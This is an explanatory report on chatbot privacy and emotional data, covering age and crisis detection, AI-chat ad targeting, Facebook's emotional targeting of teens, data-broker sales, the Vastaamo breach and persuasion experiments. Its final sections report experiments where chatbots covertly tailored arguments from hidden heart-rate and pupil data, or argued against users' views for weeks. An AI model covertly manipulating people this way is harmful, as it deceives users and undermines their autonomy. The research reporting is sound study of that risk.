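An adult whom OpenAI's system wrongly treats as a teenager can verify their age through another company, Persona, with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes the selfie or document within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops predicting the person's age. Correcting a wrong inference therefore requires giving more reliable personal information, though not directly to OpenAI.

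Two of the signals in OpenAI's description of age prediction, topics and time of day, also differed between ChatGPT users with higher and lower depression scores in Sehgal and colleagues' study. Nothing in the description suggests that OpenAI has used them to predict depression.

### Saving lives without building a sensitive record

The case for crisis detection is strongest when someone has mentioned suicide only to a chatbot, because a helpline number or a friend's phone call could help them in time. Larry Magid, who runs the child-safety group ConnectSafely, accepts that teenagers have a right to privacy but argues that parents need to know if their child may be at risk. He pushed for Meta's alerts himself, as he explains in ConnectSafely's *Meta Expands AI Safety Features to Help Protect Teens at Risk*.

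This is a good argument for trying such systems, but the companies don't report in their announcements whether fewer people came to harm. OpenAI measured whether ChatGPT responded as the company's policies require, not what happened to the user.

The main objection to detection is that it turns a private conversation into a judgment about someone's mental health, which other people could then see or misuse. A "suicide risk" flag is much easier to search for than a sad remark among thousands of messages, and it can be wrong. According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, its system deliberately flags fiction about suicide and people asking how to help a friend. This does little harm when the result is a banner that the user can dismiss, but it would do much more if someone later read a stored list of banners as a list of suicidal users.

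Human review reduces false alarms, but it requires a stranger to read the conversation. A false alarm sent to a parent does more harm than an unnecessary banner, and even a correct alert could make things worse for a teenager who is afraid of that parent. People who know about the alerts may also stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, and the system would then miss some of the people it was meant to find.

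The companies have tried to limit these harms. Anthropic's banner can help without anyone outside the company learning about the conversation. OpenAI's and Meta's alerts leave out what the person wrote. OpenAI keeps safety summaries for a limited time and says they aren't meant for personalisation. It also keeps a separate memory for its health feature, ChatGPT Health, according to its *Health privacy policy*.

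These designs limit who sees the information and what the company uses it for, but the company still has it. OpenAI separates safety summaries from memory through a rule about their use, which it could change or break. Users also can't opt out completely. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that turning off memory doesn't turn off the safety features, which may use information from earlier conversations even in a temporary chat.

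OpenAI has a good reason not to let users switch off safety summaries, since someone in danger might do so. But its announcement of the summaries describes no way for users to read or correct them, although they can do both with ChatGPT's memory summary. A person whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as suicidal may not find out why its answers have become more cautious.

A better design would delete the flag once the banner appeared, unless the person agreed to further help. But a system with no record of earlier flags can't detect a risk that builds up over several days, which is why OpenAI says it uses safety summaries. A fixed, published deletion date would be a reasonable compromise. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that it keeps the summaries for "a limited time", and Anthropic's protocol gives no retention period for its flags.

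### What users believe protects their chats

Many people who confide in chatbots misunderstand what protects them. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). The researchers left the word "privacy" out of the recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were already worried about it.

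HIPAA, the US law that covers medical records, applies to certain healthcare organisations and the businesses that handle data for them. Most general-purpose chatbots fall outside it, but seven of the 21 people believed that HIPAA or similar health privacy rules protected their conversations. One reasoned that a chatbot trained on so much research should also follow the relevant laws. Another remembered signing confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar.

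Seventeen participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they wrote, and 13 said they never read privacy policies. Some thought their feelings needed less protection than their bank details. One man hadn't wanted to burden his wife with his worries about his weight, yet he worried about hackers mainly if they might get a credit card or information about the children at school. Kwesi and colleagues use the term "intangible vulnerability" to describe how people underrate the harm that emotional disclosures can do because it is harder to picture than a stolen card.

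Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, and ten took precautions. Some left out names and dates. One asked the chatbot to tell a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed the character's problems instead of her own. Another used a VPN, which hides a user's internet address.

Like redaction, such measures do little to protect users from the operator, because it knows whose account it is. One participant had changed a ChatGPT setting so that OpenAI wouldn't train models on her messages, but this setting is separate from memory and from the company's safety checks.

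The interviews covered only 21 people, all recruited through one website, so they can't show how common these beliefs are among all chatbot users. They also took place before ChatGPT began drawing on past chats in the background, so users may now know more about memory, or have more misconceptions about it.

Nine participants wanted chatbots to recognise conversations about mental health automatically and offer privacy options, such as deleting the chat afterwards. That could help people who are too upset to look through the settings. But to offer these options, the software would first have to infer that the person was talking about their mental health. That inference would add to the sensitive information the participants wanted to protect, unless it was made on the user's device or discarded straight away.

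## Cases of emotional data being sold, exposed or used for advertising

Companies have marketed emotional data and criminals have exploited it, though the people Kwesi and colleagues interviewed found it easier to picture a stolen bank card than the misuse of what they had told a chatbot about their feelings. The cases below show that such marketing and exploitation can happen, but not how often, and several involve data unrelated to chatbots.

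### Facebook and insecure teenagers

On 1 May 2017, *The Australian* newspaper reported on a confidential 23-page document from Facebook's Australian office. Two executives had written it, reportedly as part of a pitch to a major bank, according to SFist (2017). It described reaching people as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". IAPP's *Leak reveals Facebook ad campaign targeting teens' emotional states* lists the feelings that Facebook could supposedly pinpoint, including "worthless", "insecure", "stressed" and "a failure". The document also covered when young users were interested in losing weight or in "looking good and body confidence".

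Facebook inferred these feelings from how teenagers used the service. The leak documented a sales pitch, but no advert aimed at an insecure teenager.

Facebook called the newspaper's premise misleading. In *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017), the company said it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target adverts. It admitted that the research had not gone through its normal review process.

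Sarah Wynn-Williams, a director of global public policy at Facebook until 2017, contradicted that denial under oath in April 2025. She told a US Senate subcommittee that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless and shared this with advertisers, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). Her best-known example was that when a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, the company treated it as a good moment to show her a beauty product.

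In written answers, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she added that this "emotional targeting" was widespread throughout her years at the company and drew on posts, photos, private conversations and information bought from data brokers. She cited a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, and a 2016 guide for advertisers on how to "tap into emotions". Neither proves her claim, because companies apply to patent many methods they never use, and marketers appealed to emotion long before they had data on individuals.

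That month, Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, published internal Facebook messages that are harder to dismiss. As staff discussed how to respond to the newspaper, Joel Kaplan, then a vice president, asked whether the company was unable to confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer. The exchange fits badly with the flat denial that Facebook published, though it doesn't prove that the company targeted people this way.

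Meta, formerly Facebook, dismissed Wynn-Williams's memoir as a mix of old claims and false accusations, and pointed to its 2017 statement when asked about the targeting. By September 2025, it had not questioned the accuracy of the messages, according to *Grassley, Blackburn, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (2025), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. By then the senators had also obtained a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24, which looked at the emotional triggers that make young people share brands' material. They argued that the presentation appeared to contradict the 2017 denial. It seems weaker evidence than that, since a survey of 1,000 people is ordinary market research and doesn't let anyone target a particular teenager. In July 2026, Grassley's office was still asking Meta for a full answer.

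There is good evidence that Facebook studied young people's emotions and promoted the results to advertisers. The main source for the claim that advertisers could reach a particular girl just when she felt worthless is Wynn-Williams, who worked in policy rather than advertising and is in a legal dispute with the company. Nobody has published figures on how accurate the inferences were. A girl might delete a selfie because it was blurred, not because she felt bad about her looks, but a cosmetics company would lose little by showing her the advert anyway.

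### Adverts based on conversations with AI

Meta and OpenAI both now use people's conversations with their chatbots to choose adverts. Meta (2025) announced the change in October 2025 and applied it to voice chats as well as text. OpenAI explains its system in *Ads in ChatGPT*.

| | Meta AI | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 16 December 2025 | 9 February 2026, as a test in the US |
| Where the adverts appear | Facebook and Instagram | Below ChatGPT's answers |
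| Who sees them | Users in most regions | Adults on the Free and Go plans in some countries |
| Stated health exclusion | Meta doesn't use conversations about health to show adverts | OpenAI doesn't place adverts near conversations about personal or mental health |
| Can users stop past chats from affecting adverts? | No | Yes |

Meta gives the example of someone who talks to its chatbot about hiking and then sees adverts for boots, which is a harmless inference from a chat log. Users can adjust their advert preferences, but MacRumors (2025) pointed out that they can keep their AI conversations out of the system only by not using the chatbot. Meta left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at launch.

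Besides health, Meta excludes conversations about religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other topics. It doesn't list mental health separately. A conversation about a depression diagnosis presumably counts as health, but Meta doesn't say whether the category also covers conversations about loneliness, a break-up or waking at four in the morning.

The exclusion also applies only to adverts. Under the version of Meta's *Privacy Policy* (2025) that took effect on 16 December 2025, the company may use specially protected information that people "choose to provide" to personalise its products, but not to show them adverts. Telling the chatbot about depression could therefore affect which posts and videos a person sees.

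The words "choose to provide" also fit a disclosure much better than an inference. They clearly cover a user's statement "I take antidepressants", but less clearly cover a conclusion that Meta's software might draw from cancelled plans and poor sleep. Meta may well treat both the same way, though this wording doesn't commit it to that.

The policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. If the sister in the invented example asked the chatbot how to help someone who keeps cancelling on her, Meta could end up with a record of a problem that the other person had never mentioned to it.

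A ban on using health topics for advertising would not stop a system from using behaviour that correlates with mental health. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, people with more depressive symptoms used ChatGPT more at night. An advertising system that learns from clicks could learn that people who chat at 3 am respond to certain offers, without anyone labelling them as depressed. There is no evidence that Meta's system has learned this.

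### What OpenAI's exclusions cover

OpenAI has published more detailed rules. Its *Ad policies*, last updated on 20 November 2026, rule out adverts in conversations that involve a sensitive health condition of the user or someone close to them, or "significant mental health distress involving a specific person". They also rule out adverts in conversations about unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and personal difficulties such as grief, loneliness and relationship distress. As written, the policy protects more emotional conversations than Meta's list does.

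But a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily keep adverts out of a conversation. That depends on whether the subject is central and whether the user discloses a sensitive personal situation. The invented message to the sister is a borderline case, because its subject is an excuse for Saturday and it mentions the early waking and the cereal only in passing. OpenAI's software might reasonably treat it as a request for help with a text message and show an advert underneath. The user guide's unqualified statement that adverts can't appear near mental health topics implies more protection than the detailed policy supports.

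OpenAI has also loosened its advertising rules since launch. It originally promised to keep adverts away from "sensitive or regulated topics" such as mental health, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* (February 2026). In April it lifted its blanket ban on adverts in conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice, but kept the ban for sensitive ones. Approved US advertisers can now promote products and services including health insurance, dietary supplements and medical tests, but not health products that exploit distress. The launch announcement still contained the original promise in August, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026).

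The same article describes a test in which SE Ranking, a company that sells advert tracking, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026. Adverts appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, close to the 25.94% for all subjects. Search Engine Journal points out that this doesn't show OpenAI broke its rules, because the prompts were shopping queries and not conversations about anyone's own illness. To test that, researchers would have to send ChatGPT realistic messages from people in distress, including ones like the text to the sister, and count the adverts. SE Ranking also found that about one advert in seven was no more closely related to its prompt than to a random one, so the matching is fairly crude.

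OpenAI's placement rules determine which conversations can carry an advert. When personalisation is on, ChatGPT can also use past chats and saved memories to choose the advert. Suppose someone discusses their panic attacks on Monday and asks for a pasta recipe on Tuesday. The rules should keep adverts out of Monday's conversation, but OpenAI doesn't say in its policy or user guide that Monday's conversation can't influence the advert below the recipe. It may have a safeguard against this, and a published rule would help users more than further detail about placement. Users can avoid the problem by switching off personalisation, and OpenAI did not initially offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

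OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks, not anyone's chats, memories or name, but some information could still reach them indirectly. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains that advertisers can supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their product is relevant. They can also add a tracking tag to an advert's link. A mattress company could write one set of adverts for conversations about back pain and another for those about poor sleep, each with its own tag. When someone clicked, the company would have a fair idea of what they had been discussing, and if they then bought a mattress, it would also have their name. The guess would sometimes be wrong, because the hints only guide the matching. OpenAI's safeguards should block the most sensitive versions of this.

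None of this shows that Meta or OpenAI has used a conversation to exploit someone's emotional state. Persuasion experiments could test whether adverts chosen this way would work better on people in low spirits.

### Lists of people with mental health conditions

Advertisers in the US have long had a simpler way to find people with mental health conditions, by buying lists of them. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data*, a 2023 Duke University report, Joanne Kim asked 37 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, about buying mental health data in bulk. Of the 26 that replied, 11 were willing and able to sell it.

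Brokers offered data on conditions including depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and insomnia, and some could add details such as age, ethnicity, credit score and whether there were children in the home. One quoted $275 for aggregated counts covering 5,000 people, while others wanted $75,000 or more a year for continuing access. Some implied that they could supply names and addresses. The most responsive brokers asked what Kim wanted the data for but showed no sign of checking the answer.

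The brokers often didn't make clear where the information came from, so it's hard to tell how much people had disclosed, for example in an online survey, and how much the brokers had inferred from purchases or browsing. The report doesn't show how accurate the lists were or what earlier customers had done with them. Health apps are one possible source of such data, and US regulators have taken action against BetterHelp and similar firms for sharing such data with advertisers.

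A list like this makes a weak inference from chat logs less valuable. About two in three flags from the word-count model that Sehgal and colleagues tested were wrong. A broker's list may be no more accurate, but it includes contact details and doesn't require access to anyone's conversations. Inferences from chat logs would be more valuable if an operator had a model as accurate as the one for Ash, the mental-health chatbot.

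### The theft of Finnish therapy records

In the most serious case, an intruder copied the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish company that ran psychotherapy clinics, in 2018. The records covered about 33,000 people and included names, national identity numbers and therapists' notes on what patients had said. In autumn 2020, an extortionist demanded 40 bitcoin (roughly €450,000) from the company and published several hundred patients' records when it didn't pay.

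The extortionist then emailed patients directly, demanding that each pay €200 in bitcoin within 24 hours, or €500 after that, to keep their notes from being published. Vastaamo dismissed its chief executive when the breach became public and went bankrupt in 2021. In April 2024, a Finnish district court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of the crimes and sentenced him to six years and three months in prison. Kivimäki denied the charges and appealed.

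The notes contained patients' disclosures and their therapists' professional conclusions, not inferences made by software. The extortionist emailed everyone a demand for the same sum, whether their notes were about a phobia or childhood abuse. Profiling might have helped to pick out the most frightened patients, but it wasn't necessary with so many people's secrets to exploit. Someone who stole a chatbot company's stored conversations could use them in the same way, even if the company's models were poor at detecting depression.

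### Conversations that users made public by accident

Chatbot users have exposed some of their own conversations without realising it. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let people share a conversation by creating a link to it. Search engines indexed many of these links, and web archives saved copies. In August 2025, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected 102,627 of these conversations for *Chatbot Confessions* (2026). They analysed 100,342 of them, 87% of which came from ChatGPT.

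They removed the chatbots' replies, replaced details such as phone numbers with codes, and had a language model with 20 billion parameters search the remaining text for private information. It found some in 8,131 conversations, or 8.1%. Most of it was fairly mundane, such as names and addresses. Only 327 of the 9,623 items found concerned health, roughly one for every 300 conversations searched. The health category includes mental health as well as physical conditions and medication.

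The team counted disclosures and didn't try to infer anyone's state of mind. The figures are approximate, because the method agreed with expert reviewers only 77.5% of the time. The figures probably understate what people tell chatbots in private, since everyone in the sample had chosen to share the conversation with at least one person. The share was much higher in the donated histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, partly because their definition of health information was broader.

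Conversations with more than 15,000 characters had privacy problems 2.5 times as often as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that people become less careful as a conversation goes on. People might instead add personal details late because the first, general answers didn't help. Either way, a user who checks only the beginning of a long conversation before sharing it would miss most of the sensitive material.

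After a public backlash, the companies began removing shared conversations from search results and changed how sharing works or took down old links. The links that Mollaeefar and colleagues collected no longer open, but the researchers had already copied more than 100,000 conversations. Nothing prevented someone with bad intentions from doing the same.

### Court access to chat logs

In 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations, including those users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit involving the *New York Times*. OpenAI objected that this undermined its users' privacy. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025) describes the order as lasting until the end of the case, but OpenAI has said that its duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep data it had already saved.

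In November 2025, the court went further and ordered OpenAI to give the other side's lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers wanted to know whether ChatGPT had reproduced newspaper articles, not how its users were feeling. But Zaman and Garimella's results suggest that a model could still infer a lot about users' feelings without the identifying details, so users' privacy depends largely on the court's limits on who may read the conversations and why.

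Courts can also demand one person's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in 2025 that the company would have to hand over private chats if subpoenaed. He argued that these chats should have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist. Some participants in Kwesi and colleagues' study believed the chats already had that privacy.

### The missing case

None of these cases involves someone inferring a person's mental health from chat logs and then using that inference against them. Facebook's inferences came from social media, and the Vastaamo extortion, the shared links and the court orders all involved things people had written or told a therapist. Meta and OpenAI do draw conclusions from chats to choose adverts, but the uses they describe involve interests and shopping.

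This absence is only weak evidence that nobody is doing it. Meta and OpenAI have been using chats to choose adverts for less than a year, and someone who sees an advert for sleeping pills can't tell whether it was prompted by a conversation, a web search or chance. Companies also rarely publicise such practices. The public learned about Facebook's pitch from a leak, and the internal messages about it came out eight years later.

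In these cases, people who wanted to profit from emotional data found easier ways to get it than inferring it. As long as databases of disclosures can be stolen and lists of people with depression can be bought, protecting what people have already said probably matters more than preventing inferences from it.

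## Experiments on whether a psychological profile makes persuasion stronger

Someone who steals therapy notes can blackmail the patients without being persuasive. Changing what people buy or believe is harder, and knowing their state of mind may or may not help. Psychological targeting means fitting a message to the recipient's traits, which the sender has measured with a questionnaire or inferred from other data. A travel company might describe the same resort as lively to extraverts and peaceful to introverts.

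How persuasive AI is and how much a profile adds are separate questions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI outdid championship debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. That may be worrying, but if a chatbot persuades people just as well without knowing anything about them, its operator gains nothing by inferring their traits. To measure what a profile adds, researchers have to randomly assign people to the same persuader with or without a profile of them. Some of the most striking results come from studies that made other comparisons.

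### Adverts matched to personality

The largest reported gains come from three field experiments in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017). The researchers showed adverts to more than 3.5 million people, matching the adverts to extraversion or openness inferred from online activity. Matched adverts got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

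These percentages are the best results, not averages, and they are relative. If 10 in every 10,000 people clicked on a mismatched advert, 40% more would be 14. That could be worth a lot to a company with millions of viewers, but 9,986 people would still not have clicked. Some of the gap may also come from mismatched adverts putting people off.

A more serious objection is that advertising platforms don't assign viewers at random. Their software tends to show an advert to the people it predicts will respond, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different people within it. If the lively version of the resort advert reaches keener travellers than the peaceful one does, it will get more clicks even if the wording makes no difference.

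*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) showed that an advert's content can affect who sees it. The researchers had three language models write adverts for four demographic groups and ran them on Meta's platforms without any targeting instructions. Wording meant for a group shifted delivery towards that group by up to 8%. Extra clicks on a tailored advert could therefore come from better wording or a better audience. An advertiser may not care which, but only the effect of the wording would show that a profile gives the advertiser more influence over a particular person.

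The personalised adverts in that test did not get significantly more engagement than the others, and for some groups they got less. The team had personalised them by characteristics such as age or gender rather than personality, so the result doesn't directly contradict the 2017 experiments. They also found that what people said about an advert in a survey could differ from what users did when they saw it.

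Studies that rely on people's ratings of messages call for caution. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) tested messages that ChatGPT had matched to people's personality, political ideology or moral values. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were more influential than unpersonalised ones. A single short prompt naming the trait was enough, so writing a different message for every type of person now takes almost no effort. But the gains were mainly in how persuasive people thought the messages were, and willingness to pay rose only in some cases, according to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026).

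Xu and colleagues had trouble getting a consistent effect themselves. In their first experiment, 189 people in China compared pairs of messages that GPT-4 had written about a smartwatch or a flu vaccine. Each pair had one message for people high in openness or conscientiousness and one for people low in the same trait. Only one of the four combinations of trait and product showed a matching effect. Conscientious people had a stronger preference for the vaccine message written for them.

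Tailoring probably caused the problem by changing the messages' content as well as their style. The smartwatch message for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and included little about what it could do. When the team told GPT-4 to mention the same features in both versions, matching worked across several traits and topics.

In the first experiment, people generally preferred the vaccine message written for those low in openness, whatever their personality. This preference was larger, relative to the spread of people's answers, than any matching effect. A sender who knows nothing about the readers but finds the best single message may therefore gain more than one who matches messages to each reader's personality.

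### Debates with GPT-4

The best evidence that personal data makes persuasion in conversation stronger comes from an experiment first described in a 2024 working paper by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. They paired American adults with another person or with GPT-4 for a short debate on a question such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. They assigned each participant a side at random, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. In some debates, one side received the other's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

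The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), covers 900 people. GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of increasing its opponent's agreement than a human debater without such data. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 26.0% to 160.7%. The percentage increase in probability is smaller than the increase in odds. For example, if human debaters increased agreement in 30% of their opponents, GPT-4 would have done so in about 44%.

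This comparison changes both the debater and the data, so it overstates what the data added. In the working paper, which covers 820 of the participants, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than human debaters when it had the data and 21.3% higher odds when it did not, though the smaller advantage could easily have been chance. Dividing 1.817 by 1.213 suggests that the data raised GPT-4's own odds by roughly 50%. GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates with the data and 150 without it, so the real gain could be much smaller or larger. Human debaters who received the same data did not become reliably more persuasive.

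A gain of that size from six ordinary facts would be important, especially since people often mention such facts to chatbots. But the data included nothing about personality or mental health. The participants also argued for randomly assigned sides, often on subjects they may not have cared about, and such opinions are probably easier to change than beliefs about one's own life.

Few similar studies are available to compare with this result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only seven studies up to May 2025 that compared AI with human persuaders and met its standards. Of these, only the study of GPT-4 debates used personalisation.

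### A small gain in a very large experiment

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation on a much larger scale. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their minds about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a percentage scale before and after the conversation.

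The team used personal data in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. The second was to train the model on earlier conversations, together with these opinions and nine demographic and political facts about each person. The third was to have a second model use the same data to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive.

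Averaged over all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes made a bigger difference:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
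| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a conversation with GPT-4o instead of reading a message by it | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the personal data added only about a twentieth to that. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. By that measure, the personal data added about as much as one and a half extra claims.

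The interval excludes zero, so the gain is real, but it is too small to be the main reason to worry about AI persuasion. It also appears smaller than the gain in the GPT-4 debates, though the two results use different scales. This estimate is much more reliable than the one from the debates because it is based on nearly 77,000 participants.

Even the unpersonalised chatbots had some information about participants, who explained their views during the conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for someone to say why they oppose a policy. The experiment therefore measured how much a profile adds to what people say anyway. A profile might add more to an advert, which gives people no chance to explain their views, or to a conversation in which the person hides what matters to them.

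*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests asking which way of using a profile works best, rather than whether personalisation works, because a persuader with a profile has all the options of a persuader without one, plus some more. The survey describes a study in which personalisation alone could do worse than a simple baseline but became very effective when it guided the use of statistics. On this view, three particular methods achieved 0.43 points, and somebody may find a better one.

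That is a fair reason not to treat the figure as a permanent limit. But more options help only if the persuader knows when to ignore the profile, and a wrong profile can make a message worse.

### What a wrong profile costs

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested the effect of matched and mismatched charity appeals in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. They sorted participants into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant then read six appeals from cancer charities, some written by people and some by GPT-4.5, and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. Some appeals fitted the participant's group, some were generic and some fitted a very different group. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get an appeal meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

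In the first experiment, personalised appeals did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, personalised appeals received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals. The difference was about a quarter of a cent, or 0.12 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.21). Appeals written by GPT-4.5 received 13.3%, compared with 10.5% for those written by ordinary people, a difference of about the same size.

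Participants in the second experiment also rated how persuasive the appeals written by GPT-4.5 were on a seven-point scale. Correctly personalised appeals did no better than generic ones (4.93 versus 4.94), while appeals personalised for the wrong group scored 4.55. The mismatches were deliberately extreme, so an ordinary mistake about one trait would probably lower the rating less.

Psychological targeting is routinely based on wrong judgments of personality. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined 41 studies and found that digital traces predict only about 5% of the variation in personality. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, well below the 0.56 that researchers got from Facebook likes in 2015. If scores follow a bell curve, a model with the lower correlation correctly places someone above or below average on a trait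 about 57% of the time.

If a matched message gains as many sales as a mismatched one loses, and 57% of people get the right message while 43% get the wrong one, the net gain is 14% (57% minus 43%) of what perfect knowledge would bring. Even with a correlation of 0.56, it would be only about 38%.

Even a perfectly accurate psychological profile might add little to persuasion. Perla and colleagues found that messages matched to personality had a negligible effect on behaviour. After they accounted for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the combined effect of inferring personality and then tailoring a message was close to zero. They also found that a study's reported accuracy depended more on the quality of its methods than on the type of model or data. A newer language model may therefore help less than its developers' figures suggest.

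The result is consistent with a small benefit from personalised advertising in general. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) reviewed 53 experiments in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* and found a small overall benefit, according to the trade magazine article *Personalised ads slightly more effective, says study*. Personalisation can help without any insight into personality, for example by showing hiking boots to a hiker.

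The evidence against large effects from personality-matched wording is now stronger than the evidence for them. The 2017 field experiments are the main exception, but their design makes it unclear how much of the gain came from the wording.

### A chatbot with access to heart rate and pupil size

A personality profile describes what someone is usually like, but a system that measures someone's reactions during a conversation could adjust its arguments as it goes. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 people recruited through a university. Each wore a virtual reality headset with built-in sensors and had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. Participants chose topics on which they had a clear opinion, such as education or social media, and the chatbot argued the opposite.

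In two of the four conversations, the software sent GPT-4 Turbo measurements of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during the latest exchange, along with their resting averages. It also instructed the model to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, the model received neither the measurements nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same throughout.

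The researchers kept the use of the sensors secret for the first two conversations, one with sensing and one without. Participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. The difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17) is large, although even the higher score was slightly below the middle of the scale.

Participants also rated their opinions before and after each conversation. Across all four conversations, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). The team left out three conversations in which the participant started from a neutral position.

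| Change in opinion | With sensing | Without sensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Towards the chatbot's position | 25 | 12 |
| No change | 16 | 28 |
| Away from the chatbot's position | 6 | 6 |
| Total conversations | 47 | 46 |

If these results held up, they would be more worrying than anything in the research on personality, because smartwatches and earbuds can collect similar signals. But the experiment can't show that the signals caused the results. Unlike the other version, the sensing version was also told to think about the listener and choose a tone, and that instruction alone might make a chatbot more persuasive.

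In a preliminary test, four judges looked for signs that a chatbot had adapted to someone's emotions. They saw such signs in 99.6% of judgments when the model had both emotional signals and an instruction to use them, in 15.1% when it had only the instruction, and in 2.8% when it had only the signals. So the model apparently needed some signals to visibly follow the instruction. However, the judges didn't assess whether the replies persuaded anyone, and the test doesn't show that the signals had to be accurate.

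Wei and colleagues treat the signals as ambiguous and don't claim that the chatbot recognised emotions correctly. A pupil can widen because of interest, effort or a change in the light. A better experiment would add a version of the chatbot that had the same instructions but received another person's heart rate and pupil data. If that version persuaded people equally well, the sensors would be irrelevant.

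Another possible explanation is that people found the chatbot's statements more convincing than its questions. With sensing, an average of 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark, compared with 92% without. If so, an operator could produce the same effect with one line of instructions and no personal data.

Before the third conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size. The difference in rated persuasiveness then fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. But there was no clear evidence that the effect on opinions had changed. One participant knew about the signals but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with them. Disclosure may therefore make people more critical of a chatbot without protecting them from it. The experiment can't establish this, because the disclosed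 conversations always came last, when people may have been tired or used to the chatbot.

With only 24 participants and different topics in each condition, the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

One conversation in a laboratory is very different from months of using the same chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

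Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk from AI, because in ordinary life chatbots can't make people sit through an argument.

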